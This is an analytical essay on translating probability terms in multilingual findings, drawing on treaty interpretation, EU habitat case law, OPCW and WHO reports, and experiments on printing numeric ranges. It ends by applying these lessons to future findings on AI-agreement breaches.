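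In *LaGrand* (2001), a case Germany brought against the United States over an execution, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether its interim orders bind states. The French text of its Statute refers to measures that *doivent être prises* ("must be taken"), and the English text to measures that "ought to be taken". The Court reasoned that the Statute exists to let the Court settle disputes by binding decisions, which it could not do if states were free to ignore its interim orders. It therefore adopted the stronger meaning for both languages.

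Probability words would be harder to reconcile. Suppose a treaty allowed an inspection when a breach was "likely" in English and 可能 in Chinese, without defining either word, and the evidence put the chance at 50%. Many Chinese readers would consider the condition met, but many English readers would not. A tribunal applying Article 33 would lean towards the Chinese reading if it saw early detection as the treaty's main purpose, and towards the English if it gave more weight to protecting states from intrusive inspections. Both governments would eventually be held to the same meaning, but neither could be sure when signing which meaning that would be.

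Some legal scholars doubt that the rule is as orderly as it looks. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, argues that the presumptions of equal authority and same meaning provide "a mere veneer of certainty". *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* describes a lack of practical guidance on when to compare the texts and how to remove a difference in meaning, and proposes a three-step method.

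According to the UN Watercourses Convention guide, tribunals in practice often prefer the clearer text or the one in the language they know best. Condon finds in *Plurilingual Interpretation in WTO Panel and Appellate Body Reports* that the World Trade Organization, whose agreements are authentic in English, French and Spanish, departs significantly from Article 33. Such habits put a government at a disadvantage if few judges can read its language, even though its text has equal authority.

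### Findings with an original and translations

States do not sign or ratify an inspection report, so it has no authentic texts in the sense of Article 33. It usually has a *source version*, which is the one officials drafted or approved, and translations of that version. UN documents identify the source version on the first page, with a line such as "Original: English".

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, does the same. Its *Второй доклад Группы ОЗХО по расследованию и идентификации* (2021), the Russian version of a report on Syria dated 12 April 2021, names English as the original. The OPCW distributed this translation on 9 June, so officials who work in Russian waited two months for it. The French version, *Deuxième rapport de l'Équipe d'enquête et d'identification de l'OIAC* (2021), gives its distribution date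 as 9 June 2020, which must be a misprint because the report is dated ten months later.

Readers can use the "Original" line to see where to check a doubtful word, but it does not establish that the original prevails in a dispute. The Security Council has a clearer rule for its meeting records. According to the notice in the UN Security Council's *8390-е заседание* (2018), the Russian record of a November 2018 meeting, corrections may concern only the text of speeches in their original language. That rule covers delegates' speeches but not the reports they discuss.

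The approved English text is the natural reference for an IPCC summary, but approval alone does not place it above the other language versions. A ministry that had relied on the Chinese summary for years might reasonably object if another government dismissed it as a mere translation.

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, avoids this problem in its own rulings because its rules make the text in the language of the case the authentic one. *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually called *Waddenzee*, lists Dutch as the language of the case on its first page, so the Dutch text of the judgment is authentic and the English text is a translation.

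### "Likely" before the European Court of Justice

*Waddenzee* also shows how judges handle "likely" when the language versions of a law differ. Article 6(3) of the EU's 1992 Habitats Directive, which protects natural sites, requires an "appropriate assessment" of any project "likely to have a significant effect" on a protected site, unless the project is necessary for managing the site. English readers might take "likely" to mean a better-than-even chance, but the French version has *susceptible d'affecter* ("capable of affecting"), the German *könnten* ("could"), the Dutch *kan* ("can") and the Spanish *pueda* ("may").

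The directive is legislation, not a treaty, so Article 33 does not govern it, but the Court follows a similar principle. It treats all official versions of an EU law as equally authentic and, where they diverge, considers the law's purpose and general scheme.

The case concerned mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected tidal area off the Dutch coast. Two conservation groups challenged the government's fishing licences, and a Dutch court asked the European Court when the directive requires an assessment. Before the judges ruled, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, an independent adviser to the Court, compared the language versions. She considered the German version the broadest, because "could" suggests a mere possibility, and the English probably the narrowest. The wording alone left the required degree of probability unclear.

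The judges first established that an effect need not be certain, and that a "mere probability" of one is enough. They then described the condition as "a probability or a risk" of a significant effect. To decide when such a risk exists, they turned to the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before harm is proven. They concluded that there is a risk unless objective information excludes a significant effect. In case of doubt, the authority must carry out the assessment.

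The European Court of Justice (2004) also said that an authority must treat a project as likely to have a significant effect if it is likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives. *In dubio pro natura* (2024), a commentary on the case, attributes the high level of protection partly to the directive's wording and partly to its objective.

Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston relied more directly on the language versions in a 2012 opinion in *Sweetman* (C-258/11), a case about a road near Galway that would have destroyed about 1.5 hectares of rare limestone pavement. Sharpston found that other versions set a lower test than the English "likely" suggests, and that English readers should understand the word to mean only that the project is capable of having a significant effect. Sharpston explained that at this first stage the authority is just deciding whether to bother to check.

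The judges did not have to settle that point in *Sweetman*, because the Irish authorities had already assessed the road and the dispute was about what they could approve afterwards. But Sharpston's interpretation is consistent with *Waddenzee*, and InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, summarizes another judgment that applies the same test.

The threshold is therefore very low. An outcome with a 5% chance is "extremely unlikely" on the IPCC scale, but a project with a 5% chance of significantly affecting a site is "likely" to do so under the Habitats Directive, because nobody can exclude the effect. An English reader could not guess this from the directive alone.

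The low threshold makes sense because crossing it leads only to an assessment. To approve the project afterwards, the authority must be certain, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that it will not harm the integrity of the site. *Waddenzee* is therefore a useful precedent for "likely" as a condition for starting an inquiry, but a poor guide to the word's meaning in a breach finding, where a government's reputation may be at stake.

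The word "likely" continued to cause uncertainty in related areas of law. Tromans (2014), in *Searching for the real meaning*, wrote that until recently no case had given the word much thought in the rules on environmental impact assessment, where people were taking an increasingly cautious approach. Campaigners also used the new case law. Sweetman (2013), in *P0986-01 Timoleague Agri Gen Limited*, a letter to Ireland's environmental regulator, objected that another project's impact statement used the wrong criteria and attached the *Sweetman* judgment.

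### The finding on Saraqib in six languages

Witnesses reported that two cylinders fell from a helicopter on the evening of 4 February 2018 in Saraqib, a Syrian city outside government control. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated; its task was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. The OPCW (2018) concluded that chlorine from the cylinders "was likely used as a chemical weapon".

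The inspectors based this on witness testimony, unusual traces of chlorine in the environment, patients with symptoms of exposure to an irritant, and the cylinders, which had contained chlorine. They could not visit the site. They examined the cylinders themselves, but a rescue organisation had collected the soil and plant samples.

The report's main text does not define "likely" in numbers or words. The inspectors explain that they considered how well the information fitted together, and they refer readers to earlier reports for the full method. They also found chemicals and symptoms that chlorine did not explain. Readers cannot tell whether "likely" meant 70% or 95%, or which doubts kept the inspectors from a firmer conclusion.

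Translations of the finding can be compared in the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 June 2018 from the Secretary-General* (2018), which António Guterres sent to the Security Council. The letter repeats the finding and encloses a monthly OPCW report that also contains it. The other versions are *رسالة مؤرخة 1 حزيران/يونيه 2018 موجهة من الأمين العام* in Arabic, *2018 年 6 月 1 日秘书长给安全理事会主席的信* in Chinese, *Lettre datée du 1er juin 2018* in French, *Письмо Генерального секретаря от 1 июня 2018 года* in Russian and *Carta de fecha 1 de junio de 2018* in Spanish.

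| Language | Letter: chlorine "had likely been used" | Letter: "the likely use of chemical weapons" | Enclosed report: chlorine "was likely used" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | من المرجح "it is likely" | من المرجح "it is likely" | من المرجح "it is likely" |
| Chinese | 可能 "possibly, may" | 可能 "possible" | 可能 "possibly, may" |
| French | probablement "probably" | probable "probable" | probablement "probably" |
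| Russian | по всей вероятности "in all probability" | вероятном "probable" | по всей вероятности "in all probability" |
| Spanish | probablemente "probably" | probable "probable" | probablemente "probably" |

The French, Spanish and Arabic translators used the IPCC's words for "likely", or forms of them. The Russian phrase *po vsey veroyatnosti* ("in all probability") sounds stronger than the IPCC's *veroyatno* and closer to "very likely", although this is a judgement about ordinary usage. The phrase works as an adverb and does not fit before a noun, which may be why the translator switched to the plain adjective for "likely use". As a result, Russian readers find two strengths of probability in consecutive paragraphs where the English has "likely" both times.

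The Chinese translators used 可能, which Chinese readers in experiments by Harris and colleagues took to mean a median probability of 50%. The most natural translation of the letter's sentence back into English would be "chlorine may have been used as a chemical weapon". Chinese and Russian diplomats on the Security Council therefore had texts that erred in opposite directions. Politics is unlikely to explain the Russian wording, since Russia supported the Syrian government and the Russian text makes the finding sound firmer.

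The documents also differ in status. The letter names English as its original, so a government that doubted the Chinese wording could check it against the English. The enclosed report lists all six languages as originals, which may mean only that the OPCW supplied all six versions. If all six are originals, "possibly", "likely" and "in all probability" have equal standing, and Article 33 cannot be used to reconcile them because the report is not a treaty. A reader could still trace the finding to the mission's own report, which names English as its original.

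A 2015 letter on earlier OPCW findings shows how varied the wording can become without a likelihood scale. The French version (United Nations, 2015) refers to the *utilisation probable* ("probable use") of toxic chemicals that *sans doute* contained chlorine, and to the inspectors' *intime conviction* that someone had used sulphur mustard. *Sans doute* literally means "without doubt", but in everyday French it means "probably". In French criminal law, *intime conviction* is the personal certainty that a judge or juror must reach before convicting.

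In June 2018 the OPCW's member states decided that it should also identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The resulting team investigated incidents where the Fact-Finding Mission had determined that there was "use or likely use" of chemical weapons. The French version of the team's first report (OPCW, 2020) translates this phrase as *l'emploi ou l'emploi probable*, and that of the second report, on Saraqib, uses the same words. As in the Habitats Directive, "likely" was enough to justify a further inquiry, so for this purpose it mattered little whether the inspectors had meant 70% or 95%.

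Syria's reply to the Fact-Finding Mission addressed the facts, not the strength of the wording. According to the OPCW, the government said it had not controlled Saraqib for a long time and supplied a technical analysis based on media reports. The OPCW asked for supporting information but had received none when it completed the report. McLeish notes in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria* that questions about the investigations continued in 2018.

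The strength of the finding also changed within a single English-language news story. DW's *OPCW confirms Syria chlorine gas attack* (2018) turns "likely" into a confirmation in its headline, refers to "a high probability" in its introduction, and only then quotes the inspectors' own words.

In June 2018 the mission published a stronger finding, that sarin was "very likely" used in the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The New Arab's *OPCW says gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration* mentioned the sarin finding the following month. The Saraqib report contains no scale showing how much stronger "very likely" is than "likely". Guterres's letter predates the Ltamenah report, so its translations do not show how "very likely" was translated into the other five languages. A translator into Russian who has already used "in all probability" for "likely" has few stronger expressions left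 short of certainty.

### The WHO–China study of the origin of COVID-19

In March 2021, experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China published a joint study of how the virus that causes COVID-19 first reached people. They graded four possible pathways. *WHO releases report on COVID-19 origin-tracing joint study with China* (2021), from CGTN, the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, lists them as follows.

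| Pathway | Grade |
|---|---|
| Directly from the original animal host | possible to likely |
| Through an intermediate animal host | likely to very likely |
| Through products in the cold food chain | possible |
| Through a laboratory incident | extremely unlikely |

The list gives no percentages and describes the grades as "relative likelihood". Several of the words also appear on the IPCC scale, but the IPCC's ranges would not fit the list. If the virus first reached people by a single pathway, a probability of at least 66% for an intermediate host would leave at most 34% for the other three, so direct infection could not be close to "likely". The grades make more sense as a ranking, or as separate judgements of how plausible each pathway is. An official who took "extremely unlikely" to mean at most 5%, as it does in an IPCC report, would be assigning a probability that the study does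 not give.

Journalists altered the grades even in English. CGTN shortened "likely to very likely" to "very likely" immediately after listing the full range. Firstpost's *WHO COVID-19 origins report* (2021), which carries an Associated Press story, describes the food pathway as "possible but not likely". That is a fair inference from the order of the grades, but the grade itself does not include "not likely". The Firstpost headline also changes the laboratory grade from "extremely unlikely" to "highly unlikely". According to Moritsugu's *COVID had animal origins* (2021), the story was based on a leaked draft, so these descriptions reached readers before the official text did.

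How the grades compare in Chinese is an open question, but the middle of the scale is hard to translate because 可能 would be the natural word for "possible" and is also the IPCC's term for "likely". A translator who followed the IPCC would use 可能 for both grades in "possible to likely". Choosing another word for "likely" would avoid this, but 可能 would then mean "possible" in a WHO study and "likely" in an IPCC report. The IPCC's 极不可能 would work for "extremely unlikely".

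WHO (2021) published a notice of its corrections to the English report. The 6 April update removed a working note left in by mistake and fixed the spelling of a name. According to the notice, the grades did not change.

The main dispute was over how much weight the laboratory grade deserved. On the day of publication, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "all hypotheses remain on the table" (Kramer, 2021, *Here's what the WHO report found on the origins of COVID-19*). According to Good Morning America, he also considered further studies necessary and was ready to send more experts. His statement was consistent with the grade, because an extremely unlikely explanation can still be true, but it warned governments against treating the question as closed. In July 2021, WHO gave a new advisory group the task of continuing the work, and the group published its own report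 in June 2025.

Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, said in a documentary on the Danish channel TV 2 in August 2021 that the Chinese experts at first wanted no mention of a laboratory in the study. He said they agreed to include the laboratory pathway on condition that the report did not recommend specific studies of it. He added that the team had finally chosen the category "extremely unlikely", and that this did not mean impossible.

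## Numbers beside the words, and words chosen by measurement

The OPCW's "likely" and WHO's "extremely unlikely" came without percentages. The IPCC gives percentages, but in a footnote that readers often ignore. An organisation can do better by printing the range each time it uses a term, as in "likely (66–100%)", so that readers of all six versions see the same figures. It can also choose the terms for each language by asking its speakers what probabilities they take the words to mean. Printed ranges take little effort to add and are supported by good evidence, but people still react to the word beside the number, so the choice of word still matters.

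### Printing the range with the word

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested printed ranges on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability the authors meant. One group saw only the words, and a second could also open the IPCC's table at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

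When the IPCC's ranges were not printed, 53% of the best estimates fell outside them, compared with 41% when they were. The largest change was for "very unlikely", whose median fell from 33% to 17%. "Unlikely" also had a median of 33% without printed ranges, so adding "very" had made no difference to the median. The sentences used may partly explain this, because the researchers had rewritten four of them to get enough negative terms, and three of the four contained a double negative, such as a statement that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent.

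In a 2012 experiment, Budescu's group again compared words alone, words with a separate table, and words with printed ranges. Participants' ideology affected how they interpreted the words, but printed ranges helped regardless of ideology, which is encouraging for findings that divide governments.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues applied the test to intelligence reports and recruited 924 people, over half of them in Australia. The researchers used the US intelligence agencies' official scale, on which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Some participants saw no ranges, some could click on a table, some could hover over the term to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets.

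Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, added a format with no probability word. Their 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. The forecast described this outcome as "likely", as "likely" with a 60–90% chance, or only as having a 60–90% chance. Other participants saw the equivalents for "unlikely". The ranges came from NATO's scale.

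The table shows how often the best estimates fell within the official range. Wintle and colleagues supply the figures for 2012.

| Experiment | Word alone | Word, with the scale in a separate table | Range beside the word | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, IPCC scale | 47% (both word formats together) | 47% (both word formats together) | 59% | – |
| 2012, IPCC scale | 21% | 19% | 30% | – |
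| Wintle and colleagues, US intelligence scale | 59% | 64% | 82% | – |
| Mandel and Irwin, NATO scale | – | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The scales and methods differ, so only comparisons within a row are safe. In every experiment, printing the range beside the word worked better than giving it only in a table, which helped little or not at all.

Wintle and colleagues also asked participants for the lowest and highest probability each term could mean, and measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. If a participant gave 1–15% for a term defined as 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with no guide, 39% with the table, 40% with the hover text and 66% with brackets. This measure penalises precise answers, since 45–55% for a term defined as 40–60% scores only 50%. Mandel and Irwin (2021) therefore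 reanalysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, using a measure that removes the penalty, and the format had much the same effect.

The last row of the table shows that participants did equally well with the range alone, so the word, which is the part that needs translating, added nothing to their accuracy. Of those given only the word, 37% gave a best estimate of about 50%, compared with 9% for the combined format and 6% for the range alone. About 11% of the word-only group put everything at or near 50%, with almost no gap between their lowest and highest figures. Mandel and Irwin suspect that such people do not connect these words with numbers at all.

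A body could therefore omit the word and avoid the translation problem. But ministers and journalists will want a word when they talk about the finding, and if the official text has none, they will choose their own, which will differ from capital to capital. An official word with a printed range is safer, provided that the two agree. In the Chinese scale, 不可能 ("impossible") and "0–33%" do not agree. A badly chosen word can mislead even with the right figure next to it. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 experiment by Knapp and others in which people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment far more when a word such as "common" accompanied "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw only the number.

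### Objections to printed ranges

Many experts avoid numbers for fear of false precision. Dhami and Mandel write in *Words or numbers?* (2021) that virtually all the intelligence organisations that set rules for communicating probability after the failure over Iraq chose standardised words. The worry is reasonable for a single figure such as 83%, but few readers will mistake "66–100%" for an exact measurement. Words alone can suggest more uncertainty than the writers intend. In the 2009 experiment, a quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that the IPCC's authors had such low probabilities in mind.

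Experts can get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts added a score out of ten to their probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The staff resisted at first because readers might think the scores had been calculated scientifically. Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that the staff got used to the scores and that the scores drew more attention to the analysts' judgements. This is one manager's account of one unit, but it covers eight years of real work.

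Vague words can also serve the writer's interests. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people use imprecise language strategically when they want to persuade. They ran two experiments, including one in which academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. That favours numbers in a breach finding, where the inspectors should state how probable a breach is and leave the response to the parties. However, the same study found that words made forecasters more credible than numbers did when a low-probability forecast proved accurate.

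Printing the range beside "likely" commits an author to nothing new, because using it as a calibrated term already means 66–100%. If the evidence cannot support that range, the author should not use the term. Another objection, that experts may be unable to justify the ranges, has more force against narrower ones, which Budescu wants authors to be free to use when the evidence allows. In the 2009 experiment, participants who saw a narrow range for "very likely" gave ranges about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the IPCC's range. Readers take a narrow range seriously, so one that the evidence did not support would mislead them.

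Some readers will ignore the numbers however they are presented. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, only 47% of the people with a clickable table opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. Numbers in brackets are much harder to overlook, and they are more likely than a footnote to be kept when somebody copies the sentence. Even so, 18% of the best estimates in the bracket group were outside the official range. Printing both ends of the range may help, because in another experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, people read "likely" as further from 50% when they saw "66–100%" than when they saw "> 66%".

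### A percentage of what?

People can disagree about what a percentage refers to, even though the number looks the same in every language. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Participants chose the best and worst of three interpretations: that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or, as meteorologists mean it, on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

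About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning. In the European cities, only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was "30% of the time". Each European group also rated the correct answer as the least appropriate. Reading the forecast as "30% of the time" turns a chance of rain into a certainty.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing *reference class*, the set of cases a percentage refers to. Forecasts don't specify one, so people supply their own. Familiarity with such forecasts helped only a little. Dutch forecasters had used percentages since 1975, but the Dutch weather service's website explained a 10–30% chance of rain as both "almost none" and "almost nowhere", which mixes probability with area.

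A breach finding could cause the same confusion. Readers might take "a 70% chance of a breach at the country's data centres" to mean that 70% of the data centres broke the rule, or that 70% of the inspectors believe there was a breach, much as several people in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. The remedy is to attach the percentage to a single true-or-false statement with a place and a period, such as "The probability that the company trained at least one system above the limit between January and June is 66–100%." Budescu and colleagues give the IPCC similar advice. Readers of the IPCC's finding on a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation may disagree about the probability only because they disagree about what counts as large and abrupt.

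### Measuring what a word covers

The second remedy begins with a *membership function*, a curve showing how well one reader or a group thinks a word fits each probability from 0 to 100%. A value of 0 means the word does not fit at all, and 1 means it fits perfectly. "Likely" might score 0 at 30%, 0.5 at 60% and 1 at 70%. Unlike a single estimate, the curve shows how quickly the fit declines on either side of its peak.

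Researchers can build the curve by asking people to rate a word against a series of probabilities. A quicker method, which Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used for climate terms, needs only three answers: the lowest probability that the word could mean (L), the best estimate (B) and the highest (U). These define a triangle. For a probability *x*, the membership is:

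- (*x* − L) / (B − L) when *x* is between L and B
- (U − *x*) / (U − B) when *x* is between B and U
- 0 when *x* is below L or above U

Averaging the triangles of many readers gives the curve for the group.

The boundary between two neighbouring terms is the probability at which their curves cross. Suppose a reader's answers are 50, 70 and 90% for "likely", and 70, 90 and 100% for "very likely". At 75%, "likely" has a membership of 0.75 and "very likely" 0.25, so "likely" fits better. At 85%, the memberships are reversed. The curves cross at 80%, where both terms have a membership of 0.5, so the boundary is 80%.

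Ho and colleagues applied this method to the answers of roughly 340 Americans from the 2014 multinational survey.

| Term | IPCC range | Measured range |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% |

They then checked both scales against the British and Australian answers to the same survey. In Budescu's summary, around 40% of estimates fell within the measured ranges and 26% within the IPCC's. The study's table gives slightly higher figures for the measured ranges, 50% for the British and 45% for the Australians. Their greater width explains little of the advantage, since random answers would fall within them 25% of the time and within the IPCC's 22% of the time. Participants had also been able to consult the IPCC's table, but had never seen the measured ranges. Still, at least half of the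 estimates fell outside the measured ranges, even though these were built from ordinary usage.

The measured scale is flawed because an event with a 45% chance counts as "likely" even though it is more likely not to happen. This occurs because the four terms had to cover 0 to 100% with no term for the middle. When Ho and colleagues measured a longer list that included "even chance", the range for "probably" began at 50%. A term's boundaries therefore depend on which other terms are on the scale, so a body has to measure its terms as a set.

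The longer list came from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts, who rated eight phrases against 11 probabilities each. Ho and colleagues tested the resulting scale on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British judgements fell within the measured ranges, compared with 56% for the British Defence Intelligence scale and 53% for an American one. The samples were small, and the advantage over the American scale disappeared when Ho and colleagues cut the list to five terms. The Canadians also hardly distinguished "very likely" from "almost certainly". Translators cannot preserve a difference that readers of the original do not notice, so a body that finds two such terms on its list should drop one.

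### Matching a word to its nearest equivalent

Ho and colleagues keep the words and adjust the numerical boundaries to fit them. This works in one language, but doing it separately in all six UN languages would produce six sets of boundaries, and "likely" would officially mean different things in different versions. A multilingual body should instead fix the ranges first and then find the word in each language that best fits each range.

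Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, tried something similar between individuals. Their participants judged the probabilities of events in both words and numbers, which showed when two people used different words for the same probability. The researchers could then convert a forecaster's word into the one the decision maker would have used. Conversion reduced communication errors in all three studies.

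The same approach should work between languages, although Karelitz and Budescu's results do not establish this. Researchers would measure the membership function of every plausible Chinese word for "likely" and choose either the one whose curve lies mostly within 66–100% or the one whose curve is closest to that of the English word. These targets differ because English speakers also interpret "likely" too cautiously. Matching the range brings Chinese readers closer to what the authors meant, while matching the English curve gives both groups the same impression, even if it is too weak. The first target is better when the range is printed beside the term in both languages, because the word and the number then convey similar probabilities.

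In the experiments by Harris and colleagues, the Chinese medians were 50% for 可能, the IPCC's translation of "likely", and 70% for 很可能, its translation of "very likely". The IPCC's range for "likely" starts at 66%. Judging by these medians, which are a rough substitute for full curves, 很可能 is the better translation of "likely", and 可能 better matches "about as likely as not" (33–66%).

The improvement could be large. If the answers for both words follow a bell curve and spread as widely as the Chinese students' answers typically did, about 58% of readers would place 很可能 at 66% or above, compared with about 20% for 可能. About four in ten readers would still place 很可能 below that minimum, which is a good reason to print the range too.

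Moving 很可能 down a grade leaves "very likely" without a Chinese term, and none of the seven Chinese expressions in the main comparison had a median above 90%, not even 几乎确定 ("almost certain"). Researchers would have to test stronger candidates, such as 极有可能 ("extremely possible"), which Mandarin speakers in the grid experiment gave a higher probability than English speakers gave "highly likely". If no word reaches 90%, readers will have to rely mainly on the printed range for the top grades.

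The change would also be riskier for the IPCC than replacing 不可能. A reader who knew the old scale would think 很可能 in a new report meant at least 90%, when it now meant at least 66%. A new body has no earlier findings that use a different scale, but its Chinese readers may know the IPCC's scale, so it should state plainly that its terms differ.

A language may also have better words than those in a translated list. *A Conversion of Qualitative Probabilistic Expressions into Numerical Probabilities in Korean* started from 78 Korean phrases. The researchers asked people to give the phrases numerical values, sorted the phrases for uncertainty into eleven groups with similar values, and had people pick a representative phrase for each group. Other people then ranked and compared the chosen phrases. A translator with such a list could look up which Korean phrase people place near 80% instead of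 translating an English word.

### What back-translation misses

Organisations often check a translation by *back-translation*, in which a second translator translates it back into the source language without seeing the original. If the result matches the original, they accept the translation. This catches gross errors, such as translating "unlikely" as 不可能 ("impossible").

Back-translation fails when two terms are dictionary equivalents but readers attach different probabilities to them. One translator renders "very likely" as 很可能, and another renders 很可能 as "very likely". But the Chinese readers' median estimate for 很可能 was 70%, while "very likely" means at least 90%. Both translators did their job well, but back-translation did not reveal the difference because neither had to assign a probability to the term.

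Back-translation can even make the better translation look wrong. If a translator followed the measurements and used 很可能 for "likely", the second translator would translate it back as "very likely", and a reviewer would probably mark the first translation as an exaggeration. Back-translation is still useful for other parts of a finding, such as names, dates and negatives. When the two checks conflict on a calibrated term, a body should give more weight to readers' numbers.

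### Negative wording

Two phrases can express the same probability and still leave different impressions because they differ in *polarity*, which is whether a phrase points to the event happening ("a small chance") or not happening ("unlikely"). Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues studied this in eight experiments with 4,150 participants (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). In one, 481 UK residents took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average and "there is a small possibility" to mean 19%. Asked to complete a flood forecast with a reason, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

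The wording also affected how well founded a statement seemed. About 48% of participants thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". In a later experiment, 802 people read an IPCC projection of 3°C of warming and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 when the warming was called "unlikely", 59 when it had "a small probability" and 62 when it had "a 10–33% probability". The effect was weaker or absent for some other projections, particularly when the stated change was larger than people expected.

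Juanchich and colleagues' results matter to translators because removing the "not" from a phrase may leave its polarity unchanged. The researchers did not test translation, however, and the participants they describe were UK residents. In the first experiment, 86% of participants completed "the likelihood is low" with a reason against the event, compared with 91% for "unlikely" and 43% for "a small probability". The Japanese translation of "unlikely" follows the pattern of "the likelihood is low", while the Chinese summary's 小概率 literally means "small probability". If Chinese readers respond as British ones do, which these experiments did not test, the two patterns could focus their attention on opposite outcomes.

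Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive wording for unlikely hazards, so that people prepare for them. Positive wording is harder to recommend for accusations. "There is a small probability that the state broke the agreement" leaves the state under suspicion, while "it is unlikely that the state broke the agreement" suggests that the matter is nearly settled. A state cleared in one language should not remain under suspicion in another, so each version should use the same polarity for the same grade. Researchers cannot check this with membership functions alone, because these describe only which probabilities a phrase covers. They would also have to ask readers to complete the sentence with a reason.

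### Scales already published in several languages

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, publishes its national threat assessments in English and French. Both versions include a chart that matches probability terms with approximate percentages. The shared percentages let an official check a French term without going through the English one. But readers have to consult the chart to find the percentages, and the IPCC's footnote has the same weakness.

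According to Ho and colleagues, another Canadian intelligence scale gives each phrase a single approximate value, so that 90% means "about 90%". David Mandel used measurements to find the best value for each phrase. A single value is easy to remember and to compare between languages, but it cannot show how uncertain the analysts are, and a reader might take it as exact. Ho and colleagues tested only English phrases, so their experiments do not show whether French speakers would give the French terms the same values.

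The European Union has gone further with side effects of medicines. Its scale has five terms, from "very common" (at least 1 patient in 10) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000). Patient leaflets across the EU use the scale in the local language and print the number with the word, as in "Common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". The words do not match exactly across languages. The term for 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is "uncommon" in English, *peu fréquent* ("infrequent") in French and *gelegentlich* ("occasional") in German. A German patient might well expect an "occasional" side effect more than an English patient expects an "uncommon" one, but both see the same figure beside the word.

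The leaflets also avoid the confusion over rain forecasts, because "1 in 10 people" makes clear what is being counted. This is harder to do in a breach finding, which usually concerns one event, with no group of similar cases to count.

The EU did not choose its words by measurement. Ho and colleagues report that when researchers tested the European Commission's guideline, its definitions of the terms did not match how people understood them. Knapp and others used wording of the same kind in an experiment, and the word "common" made people overestimate a risk. The EU's experience shows that an organisation can routinely print the same numbers beside its terms in many languages, but the EU would have had to test the words on patients in each country to find out whether they helped.

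## Keeping the terms consistent in findings on AI breaches

In early December 2026, no body existed to rule on breaches of an AI agreement, but a new one could use printed ranges and measured words from its first case. Governments had also not agreed on international *red lines* for AI, which are limits that no state or developer may cross, though several people had proposed some. Two international scientific assessments of AI already publish findings in more than one language, and a future body might well copy their practices.

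### Proposals and treaties in late 2026

Calls for an agreement on AI multiplied in September 2026. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked governments to agree on red lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Koh and Walton called for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI.

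Two proposals focus on the United States and China. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they propose limiting the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that outsiders could verify and audit.

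Under either plan, someone would have to tell both governments how sure the inspectors are. A pact between two countries would need only two language versions, but researchers have documented the differences between English and Chinese better than those between any other pair.

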